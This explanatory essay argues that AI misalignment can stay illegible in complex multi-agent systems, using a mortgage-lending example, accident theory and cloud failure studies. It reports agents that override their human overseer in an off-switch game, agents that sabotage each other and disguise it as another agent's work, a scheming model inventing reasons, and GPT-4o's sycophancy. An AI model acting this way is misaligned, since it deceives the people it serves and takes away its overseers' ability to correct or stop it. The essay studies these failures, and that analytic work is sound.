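# How interdependence and system complexity make AI misalignment illegible to humans

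## What it means for AI misalignment to be illegible

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers, its users or the public want from it. The misalignment is illegible when the people who would have to correct it cannot recognise it as misalignment with the records and access they have. This happens most easily where many AI systems interact with each other, with firms and with markets. A misaligned system in such a setting can do damage that looks, to anyone examining it, like noise, a software bug, a market movement or an employee's mistake. Misalignment can be illegible even when no system is deceiving its overseers, although much of the writing on AI risk deals with deception. The study of illegible misalignment therefore borrows from fields that have studied failures in complicated systems for longer, such as accident investigation and the sociology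 of organisations.

### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The report adds that these humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. These groups want different things, so a system can serve one faithfully and still be misaligned with another. For example, a loan-approval program can do what a bank's sales department wants while alarming its risk department.

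The same glossary defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts into something people can use. Much of the rest is the scaffold, the software that gives the model prompts, memory, tools and permissions. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own, for instance by looking up records and filing a decision.

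"Component" means one part of a larger system, whether a model, an agent, a tool, a team or a firm. What counts as a component depends on the observer. An engineer at a software vendor treats the vendor's agent as a whole system, while a bank regulator treats it as one component of the mortgage market. A claim that "the system" is misaligned is therefore unclear unless it specifies which system.

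Attribution is naming the component or party whose behaviour caused a harm. It must be specific enough to act on to be useful. A lender who is told only that "the AI did it" doesn't know whether to replace the model, the scaffold or the data feed. Legibility also depends on the observer. An engineer with every log may easily see a fault that a customer without logs cannot, so granting access can make a fault legible without changing the fault.

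### The mortgage example

Suppose many lenders use one vendor's AI agent to value houses and approve or decline home loans. The vendor has fine-tuned an existing language model (trained it further) on old loan files. A scaffold feeds each application to the model and sets the steps the model follows. A property-data tool from another company supplies recent sales of similar houses. The lenders put up the money, set their own limits and collect the repayments.

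Some part of this arrangement is slightly biased towards approval. The old files may have contained too few refusals. The scaffold may have the agent look for another comparable sale whenever a valuation comes in below the asking price, but never when it comes in above. Or the data tool may list the more expensive sales first. An engineer could defend any of these choices. The bias raises the share of loans that end in default from 10% to 10.5%, which means about two extra defaults for a lender with 400 such loans and 5,000 across a million loans.

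Bengio and colleagues list malfunction, a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, separately from misalignment, though the two overlap. A garbled postcode that spoils one valuation is only a malfunction. A tilt that pushes thousands of decisions the same way is misalignment, because the system in effect has a propensity to favour closing loans over making sound ones, which neither the lenders nor the public asked for. The distinction is blurry in places, and someone looking at a single bad loan cannot tell which of the two caused it.

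The cause of the extra defaults can go unrecognised in three ways. Lenders may not notice the increase, because half a percentage point does not stand out. They may notice that losses have risen, investigate and find no cause. Or they may settle on the wrong cause and retrain their branch staff. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Better measurement helps lenders notice the increase but does little to help them trace its cause. Misattribution is in one respect the worst outcome, because it ends the search and a blameless person may lose their job. But lenders can test the explanation, since retraining should reduce defaults if the staff were the problem.

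Real cases mix these outcomes. Suppose interest rates rose in the same year and caused most of the extra defaults. Everybody would notice the defaults, and an analyst who named interest rates as the main cause would be right, but the tilt would still be there, unnoticed.

### An opaque model and an illegible system

The low interpretability of individual models is only part of what makes misalignment illegible. Interpretability is the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, and faults are harder to find when it is low. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing techniques, which researchers developed mainly for static models, fall short when agents plan over many steps and pass work to each other. They also warn that small biases early in a chain of reasoning can cascade through the tasks that depend on it.

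Some standard techniques treat the model as a black box and estimate how much each input contributed to a given output. For one house, such a method might correctly report that the floor area and a sale on the next street drove the valuation. If the valuation is biased because of which sales the data tool returned, or because the scaffold queries the model again after a low figure, the report will be accurate but won't reveal the fault.

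A model's opacity does not determine whether its misalignment is legible. If a published formula that anyone could check by hand replaced the vendor's neural network, the search for a second comparable sale would still push valuations up, and each lender would still see only its own loans. But even if nobody understood the model, a lender could detect the upward bias by comparing the model's valuations with human appraisals of the same houses, over enough houses.

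*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, goes further and suggests that explaining outcomes that emerge from many learning agents may be "fundamentally impossible", because no single component decided them. This seems too strong, since an explanation can name a combination of components. Someone who controlled both the scaffold and the data tool could switch off the second search, then restore it and reorder the sales, and see what happened to approvals each time. The survey's point does show that the explainer needs access to several components at once, and in the mortgage case they belong to different companies.

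### The argument in five premises

The case for taking illegible misalignment seriously runs as follows.

1. Each component can pass its own checks while the whole fails.
2. The facts that would reveal the fault lie scattered among many parties.
3. The fault's effect on outcomes is hard to separate from background variation, meaning the changes that would occur without the fault, and from the system's own adaptation.
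4. When people notice harm, they have trouble singling out the responsible layer, and blame may settle elsewhere.
5. Faults that nobody attributes tend to go uncorrected.

Therefore misalignment can persist without any AI hiding it. This does not imply that such faults are common or that AI systems never hide anything, and deliberate hiding would be a further problem. The premises also do not hold everywhere. For example, the second is largely untrue of a single firm that owns every component and keeps good records, which makes the fourth much weaker too.

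Engineers have long observed that sound components can make an unsound whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society. Every part of the mortgage agent may pass verification even though nobody has validated the whole. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI, concludes from accident research that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking the components cannot replace checking the system.

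*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. They had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but the task made it impossible to do both. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, about 3 points. An operator who had tested only the single agent could not have predicted the gap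 on either task.

The teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. In a regression on the sepsis runs, those behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In some runs, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's part before it counted as finished, so each component had to pass its own check. The reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any file, and having the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

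The experiment is limited because the researchers forced a trade-off between safety and cost and tested only Anthropic's models. They also had every transcript and a single-agent benchmark to compare against, so the fault was legible to them. The experiment therefore supports the first premise but leaves the others open. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose earlier work supplied the tasks, make the general point in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that alignment "does not compose by default". In their version of the recommender task, single agents mostly paired a language model with hard-coded safeguards, while teams almost always left the safeguards out.

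OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the update's several changes had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that the changes in aggregate had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway.

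So far this illustrates the first premise. But OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday, before it had determined which change was to blame. This is a counterexample to any strict reading of the fifth premise, because it shows that people can correct a fault without knowing its cause if they can undo every change at once. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the whole product, still had the previous version, and could see the flattery in ordinary conversations. The mortgage lenders are in a harder position because the harm appears years after the decision, as a missed payment, and they cannot undo the loan.

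The same example illustrates the middle premises. The vendor has the agents' logs but may never learn which borrowers stopped paying, while the lenders know who stopped paying but cannot see the logs. Default rates also change with employment and interest rates, and easier approval may push up house prices, making the generous valuations look right for a while. If a lender does become suspicious, the fault could lie with the model, the scaffold, the data tool or its own staff. Some of these obstacles are much better supported by evidence than others.

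### Where the idea came from, and a challenge to it

The best-known early account of illegible misalignment within AI safety is *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano rejects the picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise and describes two other scenarios. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at achieving what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but no better at achieving what it cares about, such as less actual crime. For a while people notice the difference and fix the measures, but as the system grows more complex, fixing them becomes too hard for human reasoning. Christiano suggests that there may be no definite moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because the process resembles familiar ones such as corporate lobbying. In the second scenario, AI systems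 seek influence and look harmless while they gather it. Christiano writes that even the collapse that follows may be hard to tell from other breakdowns of complex systems.

The five premises need only part of something like the first scenario. Christiano's measured-goals world also includes a good deal of active concealment, such as police forces hiding their own failures because this improves the figures.

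Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in part because they depend on human labour and thought, and that the fit will loosen as AI replaces both. No AI has to scheme for this to happen. The drift can occur while each system follows its own local instructions correctly, and economic growth may mask it. They expect close oversight of AI labour to fail because the work will be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". That is a forecast. The paper supports it with a citation of Christiano's essay and offers no measurement. (Andrew Critch has written stories in the same vein, in which a catastrophe has no single culprit.)

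In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, treat society as passive and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. People have fought over disruptive technology, from the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811 to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023, and those fights changed what happened next. Jedlička asks for explicit social mechanisms, meaning recurrent causal processes through which people and institutions shape the uptake of a technology. Defenders of gradual scenarios would have to include processes that counteract the harmful loops, allow for conflict and more than one possible future, and specify the conditions under which a given mechanism becomes decisive.

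The charge of passivity is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that those who resist will lose out to competitors. Christiano, whose essay is not one of the scenarios Jedlička examines, also allowed for populist pushes for reform, though he expected most of them to be badly aimed. But the demand for conditions is fair, and it applies to the five premises as much as to any forecast about civilisation. In the mortgage market, a lender with fewer defaults can undercut its rivals, the investors who buy the loans can demand an inquiry, and borrowers can sue. A defender of the argument has to say when these checks fail. One plausible condition is that nearly every lender uses the same vendor, so that no rival has a visibly better record.

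Jedlička's own paper adds another condition in a footnote, which is that when firms lay people off, the true cause matters less than whom the public comes to hold responsible. If that is right, anger doesn't guarantee correction, because people direct it at whomever they blame, and illegibility distorts whom they blame. Anger can also lead to a fix when no one has found the problem. A regulator that banned automated valuations outright would remove the tilt without finding it, but would also lose whatever the agents did well. The fifth premise is therefore safest where no one is willing to accept the losses from such a blunt remedy.

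## Faults that stay hidden although nobody hides them

When losses rise and nobody can explain why, often nobody is lying. If a fault would be just as hard to see even if every component answered every question truthfully, it is structurally illegible, meaning that the system's design makes it hard to see. If truthful answers would make the fault easy to see, the difficulty comes from concealment, an agent's act of hiding a fault.

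### The truthful-components test

The test changes only the components' honesty. The investigators have the same access, time and money as before, and they still have to think of the questions. Without these limits the test would be useless, because an investigator with unlimited access and the perfect question could expose almost any fault. Honesty means that a person or a model answers as accurately as it can and admits what it does not know, and that an instrument or a log gives correct readings.

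Suppose a lender in the mortgage example asks why a house got such a high valuation. The model's answer is that it relied on the recent sales it received. The data company confirms that those sales took place, and the branch staff say that they followed the lender's limits. All of these answers are true, so requiring everyone to be truthful would not make the tilt towards approval any easier to see. The vendor's engineers would readily explain the scaffold's one-sided search for a second comparable sale, but the lender has no reason to ask about that search until it suspects a problem there.

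Now suppose the model is scheming. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the classic version of this threat as agents that coherently and covertly pursue a misaligned goal in many different contexts. Such a model might inflate valuations on purpose, because more lending serves its goal, and invent reasons when a lender asks. This time, a truthful answer to the lender's question would expose the fault at once.

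Some faults are harder to classify as structural or concealed. A model may have picked up a bias in training that it cannot report. This is structural, because the model would truthfully say that it knows of no bias. A vendor may keep its logs private for ordinary commercial reasons. The test does not give anyone new access, so this is also structural, unless the vendor keeps the logs private because it knows what is in them. Anderson also recounts how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude, Anthropic's model, split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other copies of itself. Each copy could have described its own task truthfully without revealing the campaign. This was still concealment, because the hackers were also part of the system and an honest answer from them would have revealed the campaign.

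### Normal accidents

The best-known account of how correct signals can mislead competent people began with the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it is an inescapable part of the system, even if very rare.

Systems prone to such accidents combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts share connections and affect each other through feedback loops, and operators have to infer much of what is happening from indirect readings. Small failures can then interact in ways no designer anticipated. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps must follow each other without delay and in a fixed order, and it has few substitutes for a failed part, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it.

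Tight coupling and complexity are each less troublesome alone. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails the engineers understand why, even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can reverse a bad decision or replace an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators do not get the time they need to work out what is happening. Tight coupling also requires fast central decisions, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the equipment, because only they can make sense of unexpected interactions, and Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both.

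At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The plant had installed a control room indicator for this valve after it failed once before. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the indicator showed only which command the control system had sent to the valve, so it read "closed" while the valve was open. Readings from the valve's drain pipe might have revealed the leak, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks, so the operators could not rely on them. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core. Meanwhile, pressure was rising in a connected vessel, the pressuriser, and the operators feared that it would fill completely, which can cause serious damage. They cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted.

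Perrow describes the indications the operators received as "correct, but misleading". The valve indicator was truthful in the sense of the test because it correctly showed the command, but the operators thought it showed the valve's actual position.

The mortgage market in the example is complex but loosely coupled, because loans take years to go bad and a lender can stop lending at any time, so the theory gives no reason to expect a sudden accident. But Perrow adds that "loose coupling muffles warnings". In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the cooling water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was running at about 9% of capacity, and its core was not harmed. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactors, wrote a memo urging it to warn other plants. The memo moved slowly between departments,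 partly because some of the company's experts worried more about the pressuriser filling up, and the company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island. Nobody suppressed the memo, and in Perrow's judgment everyone had done their job but the warning had low priority.

### Systems that always run partly broken

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, argues that a complex system always contains flaws, and that the mix changes as people repair some and introduce others. The system keeps running because it has backups and people work around the flaws. A catastrophe happens when several small faults combine, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Cook concludes that no accident has a single root cause, and that people name one because they need something specific to blame.

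If this is right, investigators can easily blame the wrong flaw. An investigator who looks for a flaw near the harm will almost always find one, whether or not it caused the harm. Perrow similarly complains that accident inquiries blame conditions A and B at the damaged plant, although nobody inspects the plants that had A and B but no accident. A mortgage lender that audits a branch with many defaults, for example, will probably find careless paperwork. Before blaming the paperwork, the lender can check whether it is just as careless at branches with few defaults.

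Hindsight adds to the problem by making warning signs look more obvious than they were. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island put most of the blame on the operators, but before the accident some of the builder's own experts had shared the operators' fear of filling the pressuriser. Afterwards the builder told plants to keep the cooling water on. Perrow reports that this proved dangerous when another plant did so some months later, and that the rule ended up closer to the original one.

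Cook's treatise gives no figures for any of its claims, and its rejection of root causes goes too far for the kind of fault discussed here. Cook is writing about catastrophes in heavily defended systems, which need several failures at once. A consistent bias in loan approvals could come from a single rule in the scaffold, in which case deleting that rule would end it. Even where several causes are necessary, some are much easier to remove than others, so it is still worth finding out which.

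### Organisations that run safely for decades

Some high-hazard organisations have very good safety records, although Perrow and Cook make failure sound inevitable. Researchers at Berkeley noticed that these organisations did far better than expected, and their work grew into high-reliability theory. In Perrow's summary, the theory emphasises training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. Perrow also accepts that commercial flying is about as safe as anything risky can be. If people can keep systems like that safe for decades, hidden faults in AI-run systems might just be the result of poor management.

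Perrow's reply rests partly on the work of Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. Sagan judged high-reliability theory inadequate because the organisations often failed to learn from accidents and let their own interests and pressure for production override safety. He also argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good. Perrow adds that the good safety records fit his theory, because most systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. Air traffic control, for example, did so once separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible.

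That reply makes it hard to say what record would count against Perrow, because a good record can mean either that the system has loosened or that its accident has not happened yet. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that it covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow concedes much of the second point, and attributes the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes. Doubt about high-reliability theory does not have to lead to Perrow's pessimism. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also consider that theory's conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But Leveson discusses the same kind of accident with more confidence than Perrow does, as *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out.

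The reply that organisations can learn only from failures they notice seems stronger for illegible misalignment. Cook himself holds that running without failure requires experience with failure. An air traffic controller who lets two aircraft come too close finds out almost immediately, but the mortgage lenders wait years for a missed payment. Good management would do little for them until they had a quicker check, such as regular comparison with human appraisals.

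### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Whether a component is safe depends on its surroundings, which in a larger system include the other components. The safety of a system therefore can't be worked out by adding up the safety of its parts, as its weight can. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that this problem remains even when a single organisation controls all the agents. Anderson notes that a group may lack a safety property that every member has, and may have dangerous abilities that no member has.

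One of Anderson's examples concerns corrigibility, which means that an agent allows humans to oversee it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves mathematically that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible together.

The first case has one agent, which can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. Acting has the same value *u* for the human and the agent, and switching off has value 0. Only the human knows *u*. If the agent waits, the human approves the action with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where β measures how error-prone the human is. When β is close to 0, the human almost always decides correctly, and when β is very large, the decision is close to a coin toss. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. If its belief about *u* follows a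 bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The agent therefore defers as long as it is unsure enough about the action's value and the human is reliable enough.

Now suppose that two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to one marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run they share a budget, and the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent is corrigible when alone, if only just. The first agent expects the following payoffs:

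| First agent's choice | Second agent switches off | Second agent waits | Second agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

The first agent prefers to wait only if the second one is off. Otherwise, waiting would let the manager run the other campaign alone, which the first agent expects to lose money, so it does better to override the manager and act. The second agent would wait if the first one did, but since the first will act, the second does better to act as well. Both agents overriding the manager is the only stable outcome in which each settles on a single choice.

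Neither agent hides anything here. A developer who tested each one alone would correctly find that it waits, but would find the problem only by asking what each agent does when the other is active.

The result shows that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. It covers two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and have one overseer. If the agents knew the payoffs and the overseer never made mistakes, waiting would never be the worse choice. And if the values of the two actions added up, individually corrigible agents would always be corrigible together, because the other agent's contribution would cancel out of every comparison. But a small departure from additivity can be enough to make them fail together. Suppose an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, and running both actions brings a fixed bonus of 0.15. If the other agent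 acts, the first agent's contribution is worth 0.55, which is over the threshold, so it stops deferring.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which real agents worked on shared tasks. In one experiment, the agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Frequent requests are a sensible way for one agent to get its own job through, but they wreck the queue when every agent makes them. Although this clearly shows that individually sensible behavior can make a whole system fail, it is a weak example of illegibility. Anyone watching the queue would have noticed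 the flood of requests, though they might at first have mistaken it for an attack or a bug.

Another experiment assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours, agents on every model Anthropic tested came to treat the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The conflict began without deception, because its cause was three incompatible instructions that nobody had hidden. But some agents then disguised what they were doing, for example by making it look like another agent's work. Truthful answers would have removed these disguises.

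Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to step in, which made the fault more legible. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages and the losers gave up their original instructions, a problem that someone who checked only for a truce would have missed.

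### When agreement is not confirmation

In an early version of a game-building experiment, Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. The agents all ran on the same model and had started at the same time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. These coincidences are harmless, but they show that the opinions of 30 copies of a model are not independent.

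Shared blind spots matter because people often use agreement between reviewers as a check. Suppose a lender has three AI reviewers check every valuation, and each misses 10% of the inflated ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of inflated valuations. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss about 5%, fifty times as many. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring the figure below 5%. To the lender, these failures look the same as correct approvals of sound valuations.

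Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this problem monoculture collapse and warns that the failure looks like "successful corroboration". It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted between models from different providers.

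Agents can also agree because they influence each other. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and treat it as a separate failure. Having each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' would reduce conformity, but would not fix a blind spot they already shared. For shared blind spots, Gradient Institute recommends checks that work differently, such as human review or fixed rules, and Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. Telling agents to be careful may not be enough. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but was not inclined to act on this unprompted.

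Agents in actual use will probably vary more than those in the experiments, as Anthropic expects, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. The lenders in the mortgage example all use the same agent, so they have less of the protection that variation gives. But if every copy makes the same mistake, an investigator could discover it for all the lenders from a large enough sample of human appraisals at any one of them. More copies of the agent wouldn't help, because they would confirm the same valuations.

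## Gray failure, in which users see a fault that monitors miss

A fault can go uncorrected even when some people see it. Engineers who run large computing services call a fault a gray failure when it affects some users but the failure detectors report that the system is healthy. Most of the evidence comes from cloud computing, where the faults are unrelated to an AI's aims. This evidence is still relevant to AI because AI agents run in the same data centres and their operators rely on similar health checks.

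### Who sees the fault

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem with a four-part model. An observer checks the health of a system, such as a storage service, and a reactor acts on the results, for example by restarting a machine. The applications are whatever uses the system, including websites, other systems and human operators. One program can fill two of these roles.

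The observer and the applications judge the system separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Every application works normally | At least one application has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Observer reports the system healthy | The system is healthy or has a minor latent fault | Gray failure |
| Observer reports a fault | Backups are coping with the fault, or it is a false alarm | A crash or another failure that both sides see |

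In a gray failure the reactor does nothing, because it acts only on what the observer reports. Huang and colleagues trace this to differential observability, in which the system can appear to be working to the observer but not to the applications.

A crash is easier to deal with because everyone sees it and the reactor can replace the dead component. A fault is intermittent if it comes and goes, regardless of who sees it. A disk fault that recurs for an hour each day is not a gray failure if the detector catches every episode, but a permanent fault is a gray failure if the detector never tests the broken part. In the mortgage example, the vendor's monitoring might check only that the agent answers promptly and returns a valuation in the right format. Those checks would keep passing while a lender's loans went bad.

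### Two failures in Azure

Huang and colleagues report that gray failure caused most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One case involved a virtual machine, which is one of several simulated computers sharing a physical one. A small program inside each virtual machine reports on its health, and a central controller restarts any machine that crashes. This machine had a connection problem, but its health reports still got through, so the controller took no action even though the customer could not log in.

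The second case began with a storage server that was running out of free space. The program managing the storage still counted the server as healthy and kept sending it data until it crashed. After a restart the server looked healthy again, but it was still short of space, so the cycle repeated. The manager detected each crash but not the shortage that caused it. Eventually it removed the server as broken and had the others make new copies of its data. This reduced their free space too, and more servers began to fail. By the time the problem was visible to both the monitoring system and the applications, it was too late to prevent the damage.

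### How redundancy can hurt

Data centres guard against crashes with spare components that can take over, which is called redundancy. If a network switch crashes, the others route traffic around it. But a switch that silently drops some of its traffic while still responding to neighbouring switches stays in use.

Suppose that one of *m* switches is bad in this way, and that each pass through the network uses a switch chosen at random. A single pass avoids the bad switch with probability (*m* − 1)/*m*. A request that makes *n* independent passes therefore meets it with probability

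1 − ((*m* − 1)/*m*)^*n*.

With 64 switches and 200 passes, a request has about a 96% chance of going through the bad switch at least once. A web search can need many passes because it contacts many servers and waits for all of them. If the bad switch drops 2% of its traffic, however, the chance that the request loses anything is only about 6%.

If only one switch is ever bad, adding good ones lowers the chance that a request meets it, to 79% with 128 switches. But each new switch can also go bad. If each has a 1% chance of being faulty and a request uses all of them, the chance of meeting at least one faulty switch is 47% with 64 switches and 72% with 128. This is why Huang and colleagues warn that adding switches can make the slowest responses slower.

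The same calculation applies to AI agents, whose tasks can involve many calls to models and tools. The developer blog cozypet describes a customer's audit of 6,852 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which contained over 234,000 tool calls, or about 34 per session. Suppose that one of 64 servers handling such calls gives poor results, and that each call goes to a random server. Only 1.6% of calls would be affected, but 41% of 34-call sessions would include at least one of them, though an agent may recover from one poor result. An operator who counts bad calls and a customer who counts affected sessions could disagree about whether anything is wrong, even if both have accurate figures.

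### Processors that compute wrongly

Some processors return wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files went missing from a database. A program calculated each file's size before decompressing it. One core (one of a processor's many separate calculating units) computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly computed 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. The program therefore treated some files as empty and skipped them.

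The machine's logs and health monitoring showed nothing wrong. The engineers had to cut a 430,000-line test program down to 60 lines to find the faulty instruction. Facebook then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent errors.

Google's engineers found similar cores and called them "mercurial" (Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Cores that don't count*). They estimated that there were a few such cores per several thousand machines (quoted in DSHR, 2021, *Unreliability At Scale*). One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data. It could decrypt its own output perfectly, but decrypting that output on any other core produced gibberish, so a test run only on the faulty core would have missed the fault. In another case, wrong answers began after a correct change to a software library, because the new version made heavier use of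 instructions that a few machines carried out wrongly. Undoing the change would probably have stopped the errors, which would have made the library seem to be the cause.

Silent corruption also affects AI training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that it happened every week or two during training. The researchers ran the same training on healthy machines and on 15 that had failed tests for silent corruption. The loss, a measure of error that developers watch during training, stayed similar, but the models' weights drifted apart. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines performed about as well as those from healthy ones. On some machines, however, the loss spiked, and in some cases this ruined the model.

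These results show that a standard training monitor can miss a real change in a model. They do not show that the change affects what the model pursues. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

### Failures between systems that each work

The cases above each involved a defective component, but *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari et al., 2023) studies failures between two systems that each behave correctly by their own specifications. In one Google outage, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of 0 for the system that handles user IDs. The system that allocates computing resources took the 0 as the expected load and cut the ID system's share. The outage spread to YouTube and Gmail.

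Tang and colleagues attributed 11 of 55 published incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to mismatches of this kind. Cloud companies usually publish only their most severe incidents, so the share among ordinary failures could be quite different. The study supports the premise that every component can pass its own checks while the whole system fails. It is weaker evidence that such failures are hard to see, because 89 of 120 further cases, all in open-source software, showed up as crashes. A few were harder to notice, such as one in which the data-processing program Spark reported success for jobs that had failed.

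Testing often misses these mismatches because each team mainly tests its own system. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check how parts work together, covered the separate systems Spark depends on. But because most of the mismatches cause crashes, a test that ran both systems together would often expose them even if no one had defined the correct answer.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

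The first bug began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. After a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic balanced traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. The second was a faulty server configuration that occasionally put foreign characters into English answers or errors into code. The third came from a change to how the software picks each word, which exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

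About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones go there too. The passes were therefore not independent, although the switch calculation assumes they are. Some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, so users could give accurate but conflicting reports.

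Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance.

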